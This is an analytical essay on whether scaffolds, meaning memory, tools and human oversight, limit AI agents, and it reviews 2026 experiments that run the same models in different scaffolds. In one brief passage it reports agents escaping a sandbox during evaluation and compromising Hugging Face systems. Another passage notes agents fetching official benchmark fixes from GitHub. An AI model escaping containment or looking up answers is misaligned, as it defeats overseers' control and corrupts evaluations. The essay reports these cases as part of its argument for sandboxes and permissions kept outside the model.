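# Memory, Human Oversight and Tool Connection as Limits on AI Agents

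## Agents, scaffolds and the claim about what limits them

An AI agent is a language model that works toward a goal by repeatedly choosing actions, carrying them out with software tools and reading the results. The model by itself only turns text into more text. The scaffold, often called a harness, provides everything else the agent needs: standing instructions, tools, stored notes, permissions and the program that runs the cycle. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, and OpenAI's counterpart, Codex, are scaffolds in this sense.

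A number of researchers and engineers now argue that the scaffold limits agents at least as much as the model does. Some blame poor memory, others weak connections to outside software, and others the limited attention of the people who supervise the work. Following one task through an agent and its scaffold makes these arguments easier to judge.

### One bug, followed through the loop

Anthropic's developer guide *How the agent loop works* traces a four-turn session that begins with a request to fix the failing tests in auth.ts. The model first sends a request to run the tests, and the scaffold runs them and returns three failures. The model then sends requests to read the code and the test file, edit the code, and run the tests again, which now pass. Its final reply contains no tool request, which ends the loop.

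Most bugs worth delegating take longer. Suppose a web service logs some of its users out at random, and a developer gives an agent the afternoon to find out why. The scaffold builds a prompt from its instructions, a list of the available tools, a description of what the agent may do, and the developer's request. The model responds with a request to search the code for whatever ends a user's session. Before running the search, the scaffold checks this request against its permission rules and allows it, blocks it or shows the developer a permission prompt. If the request is refused, the scaffold returns the refusal to the model as if it were the tool's result, and the model typically tries another approach or reports that it can't continue. If the request is allowed, the scaffold runs the search, adds the output to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. After an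 hour, the agent may have found that the logouts cluster around server restarts. It saves a note about this in a file and continues working.

Scaffolds vary considerably in how they arrange all this. In *Inside the Scaffold*, Rombaut (2026) read the source code of 13 open-source coding scaffolds and found that the number of tools in each ranged from zero to 37. Still, every scaffold that let the model act on its own gave it ways to read, search, edit and run code. In *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026) divide the scaffold into eight parts, and the table shows how these apply to the logout bug.

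| Part of the scaffold | Its job in the logout case |
|---|---|
| Orchestration and planning | Breaks the search into steps and determines when to stop |
| Context and memory | Selects what the model reads at each step and keeps notes between sessions |
| Tool and action interfaces | Turn the model's text into searches, edits and test runs |
| Operational knowledge | Supplies house rules, such as leaving the payments code alone |
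| Sandboxing | Confines commands to the project folder |
| Permission model | Lets searches run freely but asks before a database change |
| Verification and observability | Runs checks on the result and logs every action |
| Execution runtime | Retries failed calls, saves progress, enforces time limits |

de Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, gets by with four: the loop, the tools, the management of context, and some control that does not rely on the model's obedience. The argument for each is what happens without it. With no loop, the system answers once and stops. With no tools it cannot see or change the code. If nothing manages the context, the accumulated history swamps the model, and if there is no control, nobody can tell whether the agent did what it reports.

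### How weak memory, tools and oversight spoil the work

In practice scaffolds rarely lack one of these parts altogether. More often they have a poor version of it.

Memory becomes a problem because every model has a context window, a limit on how much text it can process in one call. Developers measure the window in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model's output counts towards the limit as well as its input (Bolin, 2026, *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*). In the tests for *SWE-Milestone* (2026), a benchmark of continuing software work, the models in Claude Code had windows of 200,000 tokens and those in Codex had 272,000. Claude Fable 5, a newer model, has a window of 1,000,000. The file contents and test logs from an afternoon's work can fill even a window of that size. A model's reasoning also tends to get worse well before the window is full, which practitioners call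 context rot.

Scaffolds respond with compaction, which replaces the long history with a shorter summary that the agent continues from. In the *SWE-Milestone* tests, Claude Code compacted when the history filled about 80% of the context window, and Codex at about 90%. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) uses a small repair job in Codex to show what can be lost. The agent has read a file, patched it and run the tests, and the long test output pushes the history over the compaction threshold. The agent may be unable to finish the repair if the summary keeps the patch but drops the test failures, and it may forget its own fix if the summary keeps the failures but drops the decision about the patch.

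The full transcript still exists on disk, but Tirmazi and colleagues say that going back to it costs too much. For a history of 800,000 tokens, a fresh 100,000-token summary from Claude Fable 5 would cost $13 and take about 26 minutes, and the agent would need a new one for every query.

In the logout case, the agent might lose the developer's instruction at the start that nobody may touch the payments code. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* warns that early instructions can disappear in this way and advises users to keep lasting rules in a file that the scaffold loads at each session. Files can become outdated, though. Gu (2026), in *From Model Scaling to System Scaling*, gives the example of a note that records where a project's data loader is defined. When someone reorganises the code, the note becomes false, but a search through the agent's memory still ranks it highly.

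Weak tool connection causes problems earlier, when the agent is gathering information. If the evidence about restarts is in a hosting company's server logs and the scaffold has no link to them, the agent can't find it by reasoning about the code. Gertler and colleagues describe a team at OpenAI that built a product of around a million lines without writing code by hand. The team's early progress was slow because the agent lacked the tools and internal structure it needed. Adding connections also creates new security risks. According to Bolin, the sandbox in Codex covers only the scaffold's own command-line tool, and external tools that users attach have to enforce their own limits.

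*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes approval fatigue, in which users who face repeated prompts stop looking closely at what they approve. Even attentive users may miss faults. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports on 36 people who oversaw coding agents. They ran tests and looked over the results, but did not carry out the particular check that could have revealed a hidden fault. Their confidence stayed level across tasks, although their success at catching defects varied. A developer could easily make the same mistake with the logout bug, because no test restarts the server. A faulty patch can pass every test, and it will pass again if the developer reruns them. Adding more reviews is not a simple fix, since *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) points out that very frequent requests use up the time that delegation saves and can make the reviews themselves worse.

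### The claim and its several versions

The claim that memory, oversight and tool connection now limit agents combines several claims. Gu states it most broadly, arguing that once models are capable enough, many further gains on long tasks depend on memory, how context is constructed, how work is routed to tools and subordinate agents, and what Gu calls verification and governance. Gu uses "governance" to mean mostly permissions, checks and audit trails, and mentions human attention only as one of the resources whose use evaluators should count.

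Others focus on the people who work with agents. Haldar, in *Human-Agent Interaction Is Becoming the Bottleneck*, observes that someone working with agents can get through ten times as much work as usual in a day and then be unable to reconstruct what was done. McAteer (2026), in *The Evolution of the Agent Harness*, expects models to absorb most of the scaffold through training, leaving a scaffold that mainly serves human attention. Kumar, in *Berkley AI summit*, notes from a meeting on agents, instead lists limited connectors and brittle handling of new tools first among the reasons why agents had not yet taken off.

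None of these authors argues for all three parts as a single thesis, and they do not fully agree. If McAteer is right, work on memory and tools gives a temporary advantage, while work on oversight has lasting value. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) gives this some support, observing that scaffolds tend to get simpler as models improve. Gu replies that a stronger model may make system failures rarer, but something outside the model must still determine which actions it may take.

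A version that an experiment could refute goes like this. Take one model, leave its weights alone, change only the memory, the oversight or the tools around it, and performance rises by a large amount. In symbols, let P(m, s) be the performance of model m in scaffold s. The claim is that P(m, s′) − P(m, s) is large when s′ differs from s in one of those parts only. "Large" needs a yardstick, and a reasonable one is P(m′, s) − P(m, s), the gain from keeping the old scaffold and moving to the next model, m′. (Forecasters use another, compute-equivalent gain, which asks how much more training compute would have had the same effect.)

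A scaffold's effect is hard to separate from the model's. Rombaut notes that earlier studies of agent behaviour compared one scaffold running Claude 3.5 Sonnet with another running DeepSeek-V3, which made it impossible to tell whether the scaffold or the model produced the result. Developers also train models inside particular scaffolds, so moving a model to an unfamiliar one may handicap it. The effect of a scaffold can also vary between models. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed a public leaderboard that runs the same models in several scaffolds and found that, on one benchmark, changing the scaffold improved some models' performance and hurt others'.

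In this debate, "bottleneck" is best read as the part whose improvement now yields the most for a given effort. In a calculation that starts from McAteer, an agent that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes a 20-step task only about 36% of the time, if errors are independent and any one of them makes the task fail. Adding a check to the scaffold that catches and repairs half the errors would raise the figure to about 60%, and so would using a model that made half as many errors. Which of the two is the bottleneck therefore depends on which improvement is easier to make. The answer can also change as models improve, because an agent whose model is right 99.9% of the time per step already finishes 98% of such tasks, and the check can add little.

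### What counts as a gain

People who report gains from scaffolds may mean different things, such as a larger share of tasks solved or a lower cost for solving the same tasks. A scaffold can improve one and worsen the other. In a comparison that Gertler and colleagues cite, a model working alone produced a broken computer game in 20 minutes for $9. Given the same prompt in a fuller scaffold with several cooperating agents, the same model produced a game that ran, in six hours and for $200. The fuller scaffold increased what the model could accomplish at some 22 times the cost, but this result rests on a single pair of runs.

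Changing the scaffold can also greatly reduce the cost of reaching the same accuracy. In the strongest cases that Gundlach and colleagues found, switching from a general-purpose scaffold to one built for the benchmark cut that cost by a factor of about 100. They estimate that the price of running models usually falls about tenfold a year, so the switch saves as much as roughly two years of falling prices. The 100-fold figure depends heavily on the one general-purpose scaffold they used as a baseline, and a specialised scaffold may not do as well outside its own benchmark.

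The third quantity is useful work delivered, after accounting for the human time spent checking it. Neither accuracy nor computing cost captures this. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two systems whose accuracy, working alone, differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%, a difference of 96 reviews over a thousand tasks of equal size. Better oversight should mostly increase this third quantity, so an experiment that reports only the share of tasks solved could miss the improvement altogether.

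### What a model can do and what people let it do

Agents are limited partly by their abilities and partly by what people decide to allow. The agent in the logout case may be able to apply a fix to the live database and still not do so, because the developer has not allowed it. In Gertler and colleagues' scheme, context, tools and instructions shape what an agent can do, while the sandbox and permissions set what it is allowed to do.

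Anthropic has argued that the second kind of limit is substantial. Among its own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The company described a "deployment overhang", a gap between the autonomy that models can handle and the autonomy they exercise in use. The figures come from ordinary work in which both the model and the mix of tasks could change, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from trust. METR, an independent evaluator, had found a model able to do tasks that take a person nearly five hours, whereas 99.9% of turns in Claude Code lasted less than about 42 minutes. Subtracting one figure from the other would not measure the gap. In a passage that Ftrain quotes, Anthropic's researchers caution that the first measures task difficulty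 under ideal conditions and the second measures how long the agent actually runs.

A less optimistic reading of the restrictions is that models were not yet reliable enough for longer runs. For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan and colleagues surveyed 306 practitioners. In the deployed systems they studied, 68% of agents ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026) attributes such short runs to the models' unreliability. If so, many of the apparent limits on permission were sensible responses to what the models could do, and they should loosen as models improve, even without better oversight. The rival view predicts that developers would delegate more work to the same model if they could check it more easily. A benchmark that grants every permission in advance cannot distinguish between the two views.

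## Arguments for and against memory, tools and oversight as the limiting factors

The best-known argument that something other than raw intelligence holds models back comes from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. In an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), Patel describes spending more than a hundred hours building language-model tools for short, text-only production jobs, such as tidying automatic transcripts or picking clips to post. Patel rated the models five out of ten and kept hiring a person for the transcripts. Patel's main complaint was that the models never improved. A human editor notices small things, learns what the audience likes and gets better over the months, while a model begins every session with the abilities it had on release.

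Training stores what a model knows in its weights, the numbers that determine its output. Developers freeze the weights before release, so the model doesn't learn from use. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that further training tends to overwrite what a network already knew, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. When a chatbot seems to remember a user, the scaffold has stored some text and put it back into the context window. Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each pupil away at the first mistake and giving written notes to the next pupil, who has never played. Nobody would learn the saxophone this way, however good the notes were.

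Patel (2025) argues in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that training more skills into models before release would not solve the problem. Patel gives the example of a biologist who had to judge whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher told the biologist that training a model to do this would be easy. Patel objects that the lab would need one training run for the way it prepares its slides and another for its next small task, and that most jobs include a great many such tasks.

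### Is this a problem of learning or of software?

Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, accepts much of this description but calls continual learning "a systems problem rather than a learning problem". Lambert argues that models already pick up context very quickly but hardly anyone gives them enough. For example, GPT-5 Pro estimated that everything published on Interconnects would come to only about 500,000 tokens, and Lambert had never tried giving it all to a model. Lambert argues that with better retrieval, memory across conversations and connectors to work software, models should behave as if they were learning even though their weights stay the same. Lambert agrees that models without such features are hopeless at continual learning.

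One of Patel's own examples supports Lambert's argument. When Patel and a model co-wrote an essay, the model's suggestions were bad until Patel rewrote a paragraph and showed it the result. Its next suggestions were good, but by the following session it had lost this grasp of Patel's style. The model's weights had not changed during the session, so all it had learned came from text in the context window, which a scaffold could save and reload. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, similarly suggests starting each session with a set of curated examples. The saxophone analogy fails here because each session uses the same model rather than a new pupil, and the model can read exactly the same text as before.

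The analogy works better once the history no longer fits in the context window and the scaffold has to summarise it. Patel reports that Claude Code often reversed optimisations they had worked out together, because the summary left out the reasons for them.

A longer window postpones this, but it uses a lot of memory. Patel's 2026 essay *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* gives figures for Llama 3 70B, an open-weight model. Each token in the window adds 320 kilobytes to the model's working memory, whereas training stored only about 0.075 bits in the weights per token of training text, a 35-million-fold difference. At 320 kilobytes per token, Lambert's archive would occupy 160 gigabytes, more than the 140 gigabytes of the weights. Other designs can reduce this, and Patel does not think architecture is the main obstacle. Video would fill a window faster than text, since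 an hour of it uses about a million tokens.

This may be why Patel's complaint still stands after a year and a half of better models. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel remarks that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't be the show's video editor. Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* doubts that agents can do whole jobs as well as people if they can only pass written notes from one session to the next. Meanwhile, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Patel forecasts superintelligence sooner than before, for reasons related to automated AI research. Most of the evidence about jobs still comes from one employer's experience.

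In a comment on the original Dwarkesh Podcast essay, Ryan Greenblatt doubts that human learning is so different from reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and reward. People mostly notice that something went well or badly and adjust, and reinforcement learning does much the same. Models judge their own work less reliably and need more examples, but Greenblatt considers these differences of degree. He thinks some simple extra training would probably fix the models' problems with the podcasting tasks.

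Greenblatt also argues that inability to learn is rarely what limits agents. In mid-2025, agents could not match software engineers who had three hours for a task, usually because the models were confused or bad at acting as agents. This argument is somewhat weaker now that models have passed the three-hour mark. If confusion now causes fewer failures, inability to learn probably accounts for a larger share of the remaining ones.

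The disagreement matters because only Lambert's side supports the claim about scaffolds. If saved text and good retrieval are enough, better memory can come from software around the model; otherwise it requires new ways of training. Patel describes one, on-policy self-distillation, in which a model that hasn't seen a work session is trained to make the same predictions as a copy with the whole session in its context window, so that the experience ends up in the weights. Existing products that update their weights in use need far more data than one person's work provides. Cursor Tab, which suggests code edits, learns a single objective from over 400 million requests a day.

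In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and Khurram Javed argue that the world is too complex for any model trained in advance, so agents must keep learning from their own experience. Sutton says catastrophic forgetting is curable. If they are right, memory may well limit agents, but better scaffolds will not remove that limit.

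### Gu's argument for scaling the system

Gu, at UC Berkeley, applies the systems view to the whole scaffold. Gu writes an agent's performance over a task of length H as

P_H = Φ(R, M, C, S, O, G),

where R is the quality of the model's reasoning, M of its memory, C of the context that the scaffold assembles, S of the choice of tools and subordinate agents, O of the loop that coordinates them, and G of verification and governance. Bigger and better-trained models mainly improve R, and Gu's claim is that the other five may come to limit long tasks just as much.

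Gu says the equation is only a way of organising the subject. Φ has no formula, and the factors overlap. For instance, a stronger model and better-chosen context can each make up for weakness in the other. Memory and governance are the easiest to study separately, because they leave records that exist independently of any one step of the model's reasoning.

Gu's account of tools implies that as developers add specialised tools and subordinate agents, a growing share of failures will come from plausible results that nothing checks, rather than from a missing ability. Improving S without improving G should then make work faster but less reliable. If so, an experiment that adds tools without changing oversight might find a smaller benefit than the tools could bring with better oversight, or even a loss.

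The paper reports no experiments on these factors and relies on results from elsewhere. At Anthropic, a lead agent with several subordinates outperformed a single agent by 90.2% on an internal research evaluation. However, in a related analysis that Gu also cites, token use accounted for 80% of the variation in performance, so much of the advantage may have come from using more computation, which a developer could also do with one agent. According to *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, different scaffold configurations can change a model's reported scores several-fold. These results suggest that the scaffold matters a good deal, but they do not support Gu's stronger conclusion that future progress will depend as much on system design as on better models. Testing that would require comparing the gain from a better scaffold with the gain from the next model.

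### Two illustrations with invented numbers

Many engineers find the case for scaffolds convincing because errors compound over long tasks. If errors are independent and any one of them ruins the task, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 200-step task with probability 0.99^200, or about 13%. A review that finds and repairs 80% of errors cuts the error rate per step from 1% to 0.2% and raises the success rate to 0.998^200, or about 67%. In general, the success rate is (1 − e(1 − r))^n, where e is the error rate per step, r is the repair rate and n is the number of steps. To do as well without the review, a developer would need a model that made a fifth as many errors.

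The result depends heavily on the assumptions, as two small changes show.

| Assumption | Success without review | Success with review |
|---|---|---|
| Errors are independent, repairs always work | 13% | 67% |
| As above, but the reviewer also spoils one correct step in 500 | 13% | 45% |
| Same average error rate, but all errors fall in a tenth of the tasks | 90% | 90% |

In the last row, the agent makes no errors on nine tasks in ten, and on the tenth it goes wrong at 10% of steps. Review fixes most of those errors, but there are so many that some almost always get through, and almost all of these tasks still fail. Real agents probably fall between the first and last rows, since an agent that has misunderstood a task tends to make one mistake after another.

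Reviewers' mistakes may also be related. Two reviewers who each miss a random 20% of errors would together miss 4%, which raises success to 92%. If both miss the same 20%, the second catches no additional errors, like rerunning the same tests in the logout case.

The second illustration is a 60-minute job in which the agent works for 20 minutes, waits 30 for someone to approve its actions, and waits 10 more while a person reviews the result. A model twice as fast would save 10 minutes, and even an infinitely fast one would save only 20, while removing the approval waits would save 30.

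This assumes that the stages follow one another, that the agent has nothing else to do while it waits, and that people can drop the approvals without harm. If dropping them lengthens the final review from 10 minutes to 40, no time is saved. The benefit also depends on whether the user wants to finish one job sooner or finish more jobs. Suppose that only three of the 30 minutes spent on approvals need a developer's attention, and that the developer does other work during the remaining 27. With enough agents running at once, each job then takes 13 minutes of the developer's time, including the 10-minute final review, and dropping the approvals cuts this to 10. The developer gets through about 30% more jobs, although each one finishes in half the time.

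The two illustrations also conflict. At 30 seconds each, the 200 reviews in the first would take a person 100 minutes. Automatic checks avoid most of this time, and *Harness engineering for coding agent users* (2026) recommends using them to correct errors before a person sees the work. But they only help with errors that someone thought to test for.

### Will models absorb the scaffold?

The main counterargument is that scaffolds matter now but that this will not last. McAteer describes a repeating cycle in which developers train models inside a scaffold by reinforcement learning, the models learn to do part of the scaffold's job, and engineers delete that part. OpenAI introduced GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as the first model trained natively to work across several context windows through compaction. Anthropic's team recently deleted 80% of Claude Code's system prompt, the standing instructions it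 gives the model. McAteer suggests that memory, tool choice and the coordination of several agents could also move from the scaffold into the model.

In the notation of the previous section, P(m, s′) − P(m, s) may be large for today's model m, while P(m′, s′) − P(m′, s) is small for its successor m′. The argument therefore doesn't refute the claim that scaffolds limit agents today, but it does make investing in scaffolds less attractive, especially when new models arrive every few months.

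McAteer's examples show a narrower kind of absorption than is needed to support the argument. A model trained for compaction may keep the right details when its history is shortened, but software still has to detect that the context window is filling up, store the full transcript and restart from the summary. Anthropic could delete instructions because the model no longer needed them, but that is little evidence of whether it still needs the tools and stored files.

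The argument also relies on a history of agents. In spring 2023, AutoGPT and BabyAGI gave full autonomy to models that made far too many errors to use it. The coding assistants that followed returned control to people, until Claude Code gave it back to the model in February 2025, when models had become reliable enough. McAteer pictures this as two curves that eventually cross, one for the ability the scaffold requires of the model and one for the ability the model has. The account is plausible, but neither curve is based on measurements. Lukasz Kaiser, one of the inventors of the transformer (the design behind current language models), told an interviewer that it was hard to say what had caused the jump in agents' abilities around Christmas 2025, since the scaffolds, the later training and the underlying models had all changed.

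Even if models absorb each function in turn, scaffolds may continue to provide gains on longer tasks. Consider the reliability example again, but with a model that makes a tenth as many errors and so gets 99.9% of steps right. It completes 82% of the 200-step tasks alone and 96% with the same review, so the review now adds 14 percentage points, down from 54. But users tend to give a better model longer tasks, and at 2,000 steps the success rates fall back to about 14% without review and 67% with it. Whether scaffold gains fade therefore depends partly on whether people assign more demanding tasks as quickly as models become more reliable.

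Others argue against waiting for the next model. According to Osmani's *Agent Harness Engineering*, a model may have abilities that go unused in the scaffold it was trained in. A scaffold with better tools for a particular codebase can bring out those abilities immediately.

Patel's macrophage example also points to a limit on what training before release can teach an agent. AI labs can train in skills that many users need, such as summarising a long history or searching a codebase, but not one laboratory's way of preparing slides or the contents of this morning's server logs. As long as weights stay frozen after release, an agent needs stored notes to retain the slide method and a tool connection to read the logs.

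If developers learn to update a model's weights while it works, the model could also hold more of its memory internally. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that this may be closer than most people assume. Such updates would make oversight harder, because people cannot easily read and delete a mistaken change to the weights as they can a mistaken note. The computer scientist Yejin Choi, quoted in Transformer, warns that earlier safety tests may no longer be valid for a model that keeps learning.

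### What has to stay outside the model

McAteer makes an exception for permissions, arguing that a model that has absorbed its own permissions no longer has any. Vaykhansky and Shaket (2026), in *Agent harness engineering*, written for the software company Red Hat, also argue that capabilities move into the model while permissions, sandboxing and policy have to be part of the infrastructure.

In the logout case, a well-trained model told to leave the live database alone will nearly always do so, but the developer has to rely on a prediction about its behaviour unless the scaffold withholds the database password from the agent. Permissions also depend on local facts that no model can learn in advance. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a procedure that is safe in a test environment may need extra restrictions in a live one, and that these restrictions belong to the environment.

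Vaykhansky and Shaket cite a July 2026 incident in which agents under evaluation at a frontier lab escaped their sandbox, reached the internet and compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems. The incident shows why a lab shouldn't rely on a model's restraint, but it is an awkward example for them because the sandbox that failed was also outside the model. Outside enforcement has to improve as models do, a point they make in their subtitle, "Why better models need stronger harnesses". In an earlier post, Red Hat argues that the sandbox should be a separate layer because users can't trust even the software that runs the agent.

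Permissions have to be outside the agent's control, but that doesn't make them a bottleneck in the sense that matters for the claim about scaffolds. Stricter limits by themselves let an agent do less. They increase the work it gets done only if people feel safe enough to delegate more or can stop approving each action, which depends on how people behave.

McAteer expects human attention to be the last scarce resource and the scaffold to help agents use it sparingly. McAteer predicts that every company that builds agents will soon offer a policy that records when an agent may interrupt its user, what it may decide alone and what needs approval. McAteer calls this interface the one thing that no future model will absorb, but also expects it to learn from every correction a user makes. If it does, software will make some of the judgements that reviewers make now. An agent could learn, for example,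 that a certain developer always approves test runs and stop asking about them, but it would still need someone with the authority to approve a change to the live database.

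## Experiments that run the same model in different scaffolds

Researchers can test the claim about scaffolds directly by giving one model the same tasks in two or more scaffolds. Several groups did this in 2026, with results that seem to conflict. In one experiment, changing the scaffold changed a model's accuracy by 28 percentage points, while in others few differences were distinguishable from chance. The results differ partly because the groups compared different scaffolds.

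### Three ways to run one model

The simplest design is the ReAct loop, in which the model repeatedly acts and reads the result, as the agent in the logout case did. The model doesn't have to plan ahead, and if a search finds nothing, it tries something else.

A planner-then-executor scaffold divides the work into two phases. In the version that Starace tested in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), the model first writes a detailed plan without access to tools. The scaffold then gives the plan to the same model in a fresh prompt, and the model carries it out with tools. For the logout bug, the plan might be to read the session code, look through recent changes and write a test that reproduces the fault. Planning first keeps the agent on task, but the model has to plan before seeing any evidence, and the plan would probably not include restarting the server.

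A multi-role scaffold gives the model several roles, each with its own prompt. In Starace's version, a planner lists the next steps, an actor carries them out and submits an answer, and a rater accepts the answer or sends it back with a reason. Triframe, one of METR's scaffolds, does something similar before every action. One copy of the model suggests a strategy, several others propose actions, and several more compare the proposals. The scaffold then executes only the highest-rated proposal.

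The well-known commercial scaffolds are closer to ReAct than to Triframe. METR describes Codex as a simple loop with a more sophisticated file-editing tool, and Claude Code as a simple loop that can start subagents to plan or to search the code. Both have much more elaborate prompts than METR's scaffolds, including instructions to keep to-do lists on long tasks, and each developer has tuned its scaffold for its own models.

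### The effect on the share of tasks solved

Starace found the largest differences. The experiment used GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Five models each answered 53 questions from the easiest level and 86 from the next, three times in each scaffold. Starace published the hypotheses and analysis plan beforehand. The table shows the share of correct answers on the 86 harder questions, excluding runs that a software fault cut short.

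| Model | ReAct | Multi-role | Planner-then-executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4% | 50.7% | 24.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 74.4% | 71.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8% | 83.7% | 82.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% |

On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 28 points higher in the multi-role scaffold than in ReAct, but this figure excludes runs ended by an API error. During the experiment, Anthropic's servers began to return an error code that the company's software library did not recognise. This ended 314 runs, all by Claude models and all in the two planning scaffolds. They included 43 of Opus 4.7's 258 multi-role runs on the harder questions, and counting those 43 as wrong answers shrinks the gap to 14 points. The error tended to occur after compaction had removed early web addresses from a long history.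 The lost runs were therefore probably longer than average and on more difficult questions, so the true gap may well lie between 14 and 28 points.

The scaffolds also had different tools. The ReAct scaffold came from a standard package and had a web browser that the model steers from page to page. The two planning scaffolds had a web search tool and a text editor instead. Opus 4.7 scored almost the same in both planning scaffolds, so its gain came from something they shared and ReAct lacked. That could be the planning or the search tool, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

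The planning or the rating may have helped. On the harder questions, 57% of multi-role runs that hit a tool error still ended in a correct answer, compared with 38% of such runs in ReAct. This gap is wider than the one in overall accuracy. Again, though, browser errors may be harder to recover from.

Starace had predicted that stronger models would be less sensitive to the scaffold. The Claude models fitted this prediction on the easier questions, where the gap between the best and worst scaffold was 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. On the harder questions, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points, so Opus, the strongest of the three, was the most sensitive. Starace concludes that scaffold effects may not shrink as models improve.

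The unequal tools weaken that conclusion. Between the two scaffolds with the same tools, the gap on the harder questions was 26 points for Haiku, 3 for Sonnet and 1 for Opus, which looks much more like what Starace predicted. But the gap for Gemini, another flagship model, was 11 points, and it favored the scaffold that did worse with Haiku.

In a February 2026 experiment, METR found much smaller differences between scaffolds. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. It already had results for Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe, and added runs of Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex. To judge the differences, METR used bootstrapping, which means it drew many random samples from its results and recalculated the time horizons in each. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, so neither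 was clearly better. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, so it may have been slightly worse, but the difference was not statistically significant.

METR also looked for faults in its own set-up. It read transcripts from tasks on which the commercial scaffolds did much worse, and rescored some correct answers that its software had rejected because of stray spaces or line breaks. To check whether Claude Code needed more tokens, METR raised its budget from 8 million to 32 million, but the time horizon barely changed. Tests with several other models since April 2025 had not shown major improvements either. METR concludes only that the choice of scaffold makes no huge difference. Its result was not statistically significant, so it could not support a much stronger claim.

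Pass rates were also close on shorter coding tasks. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026), presented at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML, reports results for two models on 50 command-line tasks in three open-source scaffolds: Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK. Qwen 3.6 Plus solved 48% of the tasks in Goose and 50% in each of the others. MiniMax M2.5 solved 38% in Goose and 46% in each of the others. The largest of these differences is four tasks out of 50.

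A difference of four tasks may be due to chance, because agents rarely get the same results twice. In one test from *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), a model scored 73% on its first run and 87% on a rerun with nothing changed. The largest effect of switching scaffolds in that test was 27 points, only about twice the 14-point gap between those two runs.

Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, therefore compared the effect of switching scaffolds with the effect of rerunning the same one. They ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold whose only tool is a command line. Most of the tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of repairs to open-source software. The agents had to work offline because, in early runs with web access, the DeepSeek and Qwen models had fetched the official fix from GitHub in 71% of attempts.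 On the 45 hardest tasks, switching scaffolds and rerunning the same scaffold each typically changed 13% of outcomes, while switching models changed 26%.

On a larger set of about 445 tasks, the average scores of Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent over four models differed by 0.2 points, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to +1.2. This is stronger evidence than METR's because the interval limits how large the average difference could be. Liu and Han also calculate that an experiment with 45 tasks would miss a real difference of 13 points about half the time. Vats and Golev, who used 50 tasks, could therefore easily have missed an improvement that users would care about.

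Liu and Han cite another benchmark, Agents' Last Exam, that allows a rough comparison between changing the scaffold and changing the model. Scores spanned 4.9 points when one model ran in five scaffolds and 16.8 points when twelve models ran in one scaffold. Twelve scores usually cover a wider range than five, but if scores varied equally across models and scaffolds, the range for models would be only about 1.4 times as wide, rather than 3.4 times. Most of these scores come from single runs, so some of the 4.9 points is probably noise.

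### The effect on cost

Scaffolds differ much more in how many tokens they use. Vats and Golev added up the tokens from all attempts, including failures, and divided the total by the number of tasks solved. With Qwen, Goose used about 28,000 tokens per solved task, while OpenCode used about 1.15 million, roughly 40 times as many. The ratio was similar with MiniMax. The agents took similar numbers of turns in both scaffolds, so the difference comes mainly from the number of tokens in each turn.

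Some of the difference may come from how the scaffolds count tokens. Goose reports only a total, which works out to roughly 750 tokens per turn for Qwen. That seems too low for a scaffold that has to send its instructions and a growing history to the model each turn. Vats and Golev also list differences in token accounting as a possible cause.

Liu and Han multiplied each run's tokens by the model provider's list prices and found smaller differences, which depended on the model. With Claude Opus 5.5, the most expensive scaffold cost 8% more than the cheapest. With GLM-5.3-Flash, it cost three to four times as much, with no detectable improvement in the number of tasks solved.

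The reason lies in the way a loop sends text to the model. Suppose a scaffold sends A tokens of instructions and tool descriptions at every step, and each step adds b tokens to the history. Over n steps, the model reads

nA + b·n(n − 1)/2

tokens, if the scaffold never shortens the history. The first term favours scaffolds with short instructions. The second grows with the square of the number of steps, so a scaffold that leads the model to take more steps can soon lose that advantage.

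This happened with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The fixed text at each step is 16,600 tokens in Claude Code and only 800 in mini-SWE-agent, but the model took 104 steps in Claude Code and 141 in mini-SWE-agent. If each step added an illustrative 500 tokens to the context, the total input would be about 4.4 million tokens in Claude Code and 5.0 million in mini-SWE-agent. Mini-SWE-agent, the lightest scaffold, also used the most tokens in the actual experiment.

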